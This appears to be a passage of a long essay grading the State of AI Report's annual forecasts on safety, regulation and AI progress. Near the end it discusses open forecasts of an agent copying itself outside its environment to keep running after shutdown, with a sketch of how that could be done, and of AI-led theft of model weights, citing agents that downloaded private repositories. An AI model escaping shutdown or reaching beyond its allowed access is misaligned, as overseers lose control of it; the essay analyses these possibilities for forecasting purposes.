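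That is slightly better than expected, but one extra hit in eight could easily be luck. The crowd also had an advantage over the authors, because the question stayed open from 10 November to 31 December 2020. On 30 November, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which nearly settled one of the eight forecasts. Without that announcement, the crowd might have expected fewer hits. But the five hits include the ten-trillion-parameter model, and grading that as a partial leaves four.

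Metaculus forecasts are a reasonable benchmark for AI predictions, but not a great one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes an analysis of 152 resolved AI questions on the site, in which the forecasts clearly beat chance but did worse than the site's average across all subjects. Metaculus asked the same question about the next edition in *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), and 30 people answered. The question stayed open until the verdicts came out in October 2022, so only the early forecasts could fairly be compared with the four hits.

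GPT-5-Pro's probabilities provide a rougher benchmark for the 2025 edition. They add up to 3.4 expected hits, although Mowshowitz gave its estimate as 3.1, and he worded the forecast about a Trump executive order more loosely than the scorecard does. The edition got two hits. Over the two editions, outsiders expected about 7.4 hits and the State of AI Report got seven. Eighteen forecasts are too few to be sure, but they give no sign that the report's predictions were more likely to come true than outsiders thought.

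### Todd's review of other AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026) scored AI forecasts in a different way and got a different picture. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he compared 18 months of results with numerical forecasts from groups including AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

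Almost all had expected slower progress. Todd himself forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic.

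Most forecasters were too slow, while Benaich and Hogarth blame their misses on being too early, but the two records cover different kinds of predictions. Todd scored mostly test results and revenue, while many of Benaich and Hogarth's misses were about deals and politics. Their format also hides underestimates. In 2022 they predicted that a big technology company would invest over $1 billion in an AI company, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. That counts as a hit, as it would have if Microsoft had invested $1.1 billion. Todd's method records the direction and size of an error and lets readers compare different people's answers to the same question.

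It has weaknesses too, since Todd was partly grading himself and some of his early figures were not formal forecasts. The results of his questions also tend to move together, because faster progress in AI raises most of them at once. Forecasters also overestimated at least one result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, against an actual 81%.

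A forecast that comes true late can be scored by how fast events moved compared with the prediction, rather than counted as a plain miss. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They estimated that the numerical measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that to about 75% in July 2026. On the same scale, the 2018 forecast about chips and the trade war would score about 25%, since what Benaich and Hogarth expected within one year took about four.

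## What the forecasts on AI safety, regulation and the pace of progress got right and wrong

The 15 of 69 graded forecasts that bear most directly on AI risk concern how AI companies behave, how governments regulate them and how fast the technology improves. The State of AI Report graded six as hits, four as partials and five as misses, a little below its overall record. Some forecasts graded as misses later came true, and several of the hits and partials were graded too generously.

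### Secrecy, company structure and money for safety

Benaich and Hogarth predicted in 2018 that a major research institution would "go dark", meaning it would stop publishing key work openly, "due to geopolitical concerns". A year later they called this a hit, citing two examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, had decided to keep its research private by default. OpenAI had released only a reduced version of its language model GPT-2.

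Neither MIRI nor OpenAI had a geopolitical motive. MIRI worried that its results could help others build dangerous AI sooner. OpenAI worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, and it released the full model in November 2019. The forecast got the event roughly right but the reason wrong, so I'd grade it partly correct. AI companies did become more secretive. In 2023, OpenAI didn't even disclose GPT-4's size, citing competition as well as safety. In 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. That restriction had a clear geopolitical side, but it didn't concern the publication of research.

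The 2019 edition predicted that at least one major AI company would substantially change how it was governed. The verdict was "Nope, business as usual." OpenAI had made such a change in March 2019, when it set up a capped-profit company under its original non-profit, but that was three months before the forecast. In 2022 the authors upgraded the miss to a hit because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may legally weigh a public mission against profit. Anthropic doesn't fit the forecast either, because its founders started it in 2021, after the forecast's window had closed, and a new company has no earlier governance to change.

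A better example came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares, while the non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the equity. This was a substantial change at a major company, but it came five years late. Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have revealed little about safety, because it would be correct whether a company tightened or loosened the limits on itself.

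The 2021 forecast that Anthropic would become a "third pole" of AGI research was also early. A year later Hogarth and Benaich wrote "Not yet". In October 2026 Benaich described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the Intelligence Index, a broad measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's best model scored 58 and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53, according to PyTorchKR. Hogarth and Benaich had picked the right company, but they had expected it to rise through published research, and it rose largely by building and selling models.

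Anthropic's commercial success makes another forecast hard to grade. In 2022, the State of AI Report predicted that "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" would receive more than $100 million within a year, as more people saw the risk of letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety. The scorecard graded this a hit, citing a deal worth up to $4 billion for Anthropic in September 2023. Elsewhere, the report cites the $450 million that Anthropic raised that May.

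Anthropic did a lot of alignment research, but it was also building increasingly capable models to sell, which was the concern behind the forecast. It had already raised $580 million in April 2022, six months before the forecast, so $100 million was a very low threshold if Anthropic counts as a dedicated alignment organisation. The scorecard gives no figure for organisations that work only on alignment, so I would grade this a partial at most.

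### Regulation

The State of AI Report predicted in 2022 that an elected politician in the UK, the US or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs, which work under graded levels of containment, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous pathogens. A year later, the report graded the prediction a miss because no politician had backed that approach, although calls for regulation had grown.

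The forecast was a near miss. In September 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence from an independent oversight body. That month Anthropic adopted safety levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels, but this was a company policy that no politician had required.

Benaich did better in 2023, when he predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". He graded the prediction a hit because summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul had produced only declarations and voluntary promises. The one exception was a legally binding convention on AI that the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU) opened for signature in September 2024. The US, the UK and the EU all signed it. But the convention exempts national security and could not take effect until enough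 countries ratified it, so "limited progress" is still a fair description.

China has since tried to take the lead in global AI governance. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). Launching an organisation goes further than issuing another declaration, but it doesn't by itself bind any AI developer.

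In 2025 Benaich predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. The State of AI Report found no emergency debate triggered by an attack, but graded the prediction "partial" because the UN Security Council discussed AI risks on 23 September 2026. That discussion wasn't the first either, since the Security Council had already met about AI in July 2023, so I'd call the prediction a miss.

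In 2024 Benaich predicted that early implementation of the EU AI Act would be softer than expected because lawmakers feared they had gone too far. He scored this as partly correct in October 2025, because the European Commission was phasing in the obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose models. But the Act already provided for both when lawmakers passed it, before he made the forecast. The best evidence for the forecast came a month after he scored it, when the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

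For his 2025 forecast about President Trump to come true, Trump had to issue an executive order banning state AI laws, and the Supreme Court had to rule it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025, but it didn't itself ban any state law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it directed federal agencies to begin legal challenges to state AI laws seen as "onerous" or possibly unconstitutional. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, and it did not target state laws on child safety, data-centre permits and government procurement.

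Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* set out how the forecast would be scored. A hit required a Supreme Court ruling, and injunctions from lower courts would count toward a partial. If the lawsuits didn't reach the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". The scorecard gives the forecast a partial but reports no such ruling and mentions no injunctions, so by the published test it should be a miss. The forecast was always unlikely to come true, because the order, a lawsuit, the appeals and a Supreme Court decision all had to happen within twelve months.

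### The pace of progress

Benaich graded his 2023 forecast of a training run costing over $1 billion as a miss, and wrote "let's give it another year". The State of AI Report now considers the forecast overtaken by events, but doesn't name a model or give a cost. Companies rarely publish these figures, and the total depends on whether it covers only the computing for the final training run or the whole project, including staff and failed experiments, which costs much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, so Benaich may have been only months early.

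Benaich's 2023 prediction that self-improving agents would "crush" the best existing results in a complex environment, such as a big-budget video game or science, was also a miss. In his 2026 launch essay, he cited autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to show how far agents had come. An agent edits the code that trains a model, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change if the model improves. It can repeat this all night on one GPU. But he wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated sustained self-improvement without people.

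In October 2024 Benaich predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1, which reasons through a problem before answering, on a range of tests. DeepSeek-R1 did so three months later, in January 2025. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives the scores from DeepSeek's own paper. R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 97.3% to 96.4% on MATH-500, and 49.2% to 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks, so R1 led by only one or two of them, and o1 stayed ahead on some other tests.

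It is still fair to count the forecast as correct, because it didn't require a large margin. Even a tie would have mattered for AI risk, because once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), it can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards.

The same edition included a forecast that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, wrote a paper that passed review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference. Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, so including them made the forecast easier to meet, but the paper matched the forecast's wording closely enough.

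In 2025 Benaich made a more ambitious prediction, that agents would carry a "meaningful scientific discovery" through from hypothesis to paper. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* explained that people could choose the broad field and provide equipment, but not supply the central idea. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, fell just short of that standard. It had found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case since 1969, but people had chosen the problem, written the program that scored the answers and decided that the result mattered.

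The prediction was scored as partial because discoveries had been reported from three systems, but their importance was disputed. In the spring, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had found that the best agents scored below 20% on tasks that involve replicating a whole paper, though newer models may well do better.

The results in mathematics are much stronger. Benaich reported that by October 2026, Epoch AI's collection of open problems included nine solutions involving AI, four of which AI had found autonomously. These results don't change the verdict from partial to correct, because mathematicians had posed the questions. But answering questions that defeated experts is a major advance even if the AI didn't choose them, so anyone who looked only at the verdict would underestimate how far AI had come.

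The last forecast about pace was that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (now called Arena) or Artificial Analysis. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on Arena's web development board, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had "all but erased" America's lead. The scorecard counts this as a hit, with the caveat that the lead was on one task board.

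Before the grading, the State of AI Report had warned that a "narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and asked for a result covering broad capability. Web development is one task, so the prediction should be graded as partly correct. On the Intelligence Index in October, the best Chinese open model scored 46 points, 12 fewer than Anthropic's model, according to PyTorchKR.

The forecasts on secrecy, alignment money and the Chinese lab now count as partials, and those on Trump and the UN as misses. These changes lower the corrected strict hit rate for the whole record from 43% to 39%, and the half-credit rate from 54% to 51%.

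### The open forecasts for 2027

The 2026 edition has nine forecasts, due for grading in October 2027. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), the Korean blogger Lee (2026) rated how easily outsiders could grade each one from public information.

| Forecast | Ease of grading, according to Lee |
|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard makes a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents | Easy |
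| A US regulator or exchange blames an abnormal share-price move on similar orders from retail investors' AI agents | Easy |
| A US state makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents | Easy |
| US AI labs launch frontier cyberdefence products | Easy |
| An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights of a leading lab's closed frontier model | Medium |
| A deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps running after its original is shut down | Medium |
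| An agent halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, with the same model | Hard |
| An autonomous AI team sets its own agenda and beats human-led model research on equal time and compute | Hard |
| "AGI 2027." | Impossible |

Anyone who stole the complete weights of a closed model could run it without its developer's safeguards. OpenAI's agents downloaded private repositories from Hugging Face, which is a partial precedent. But a lab might not notice a theft, or might keep it secret, so if the prediction is scored as a miss in 2027, that would mean only that nobody had reported a theft. It could also be hard to establish whether AI led the attack or only helped human hackers.

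The self-copying forecast applies to deployed agents, so an escape from a company's internal tests wouldn't count. It doesn't specify what the agent has to copy. To become fully independent, the agent would need the model's weights, which are very large and, for closed models, closely guarded. It would be much easier for the agent to move just its instructions and memory to another computer and keep using the same model over the internet, though the developer could stop this by cutting off access.

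The forecast about research teams requires a controlled comparison in which the AI team and the human-led team get the same time and computing power. Benaich hopes it will show whether models can have better research taste than the best researchers. Lee objects that nobody has settled who decides which team won. The AI labs are best placed to run the comparison, and they can choose whether to publish it. Anthropic's existing figures won't resolve the forecast, because its researchers still set the tasks.

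### Can anyone grade "AGI 2027."?

As written, no. The website's explanation, as Lee reports it, is only that AI is advancing so fast that it expects AGI in 2027. Lee compares this with two groups that define what they are forecasting:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.
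- The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, forecasts an "automated coder" that could replace the people who write code at an AI lab. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

The dates differ so much partly because they forecast different things. But AI nearly reached one of LEAP's shorter-term forecasts more than half a year early. The experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours in early May, around the time of the survey.

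If Benaich used the 2022 deck's definition of AGI, which covers all economically valuable tasks, the forecast would be very unlikely to come true. Physical work would count, and he wrote in October 2026 that robotics was only approaching its "GPT-2 moment", a comparison with a language model from 2019. If AGI meant doing most office work, the forecast could easily come true, and some people would already call today's systems AGI.

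The deadline is unclear as well. "2027" presumably includes December, but the next edition is due in October.

Lee concedes that the forecast may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth edition, and that leaving out a disputed definition could be the honest choice. I'm not convinced, because the verdict will count towards the published hit rate. Benaich could still publish a definition now, before he knows how the year turns out.

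### What the authors have never forecast

None of the 78 forecasts gives a probability of an AI catastrophe, and none covers more than about a year. The State of AI Report labels seven as safety forecasts. The four it has graded, on secrecy, governance, funding and a UN or NATO debate, were mostly about how people and institutions respond to risk. The forecasts on stolen weights and self-copying agents are the first whose main event is something dangerous an AI system does.

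Forecasters can check longer forecasts along the way, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with AI 2027. They measured progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put its rapid takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then pushed that range back to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Readers can see how a year of evidence changed their view of later years, which a list of separate one-year forecasts doesn't allow.

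Yearly forecasts of catastrophe wouldn't help much either. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%. The chance of no catastrophe in the eight years since the first edition is 0.99⁸, or 92%, on the first estimate and 0.90⁸, or 43%, on the second. Eight years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one. This assumes the risk is the same every year. If it rises as AI becomes more capable, the years since 2018 are an even poorer guide to the next eight.
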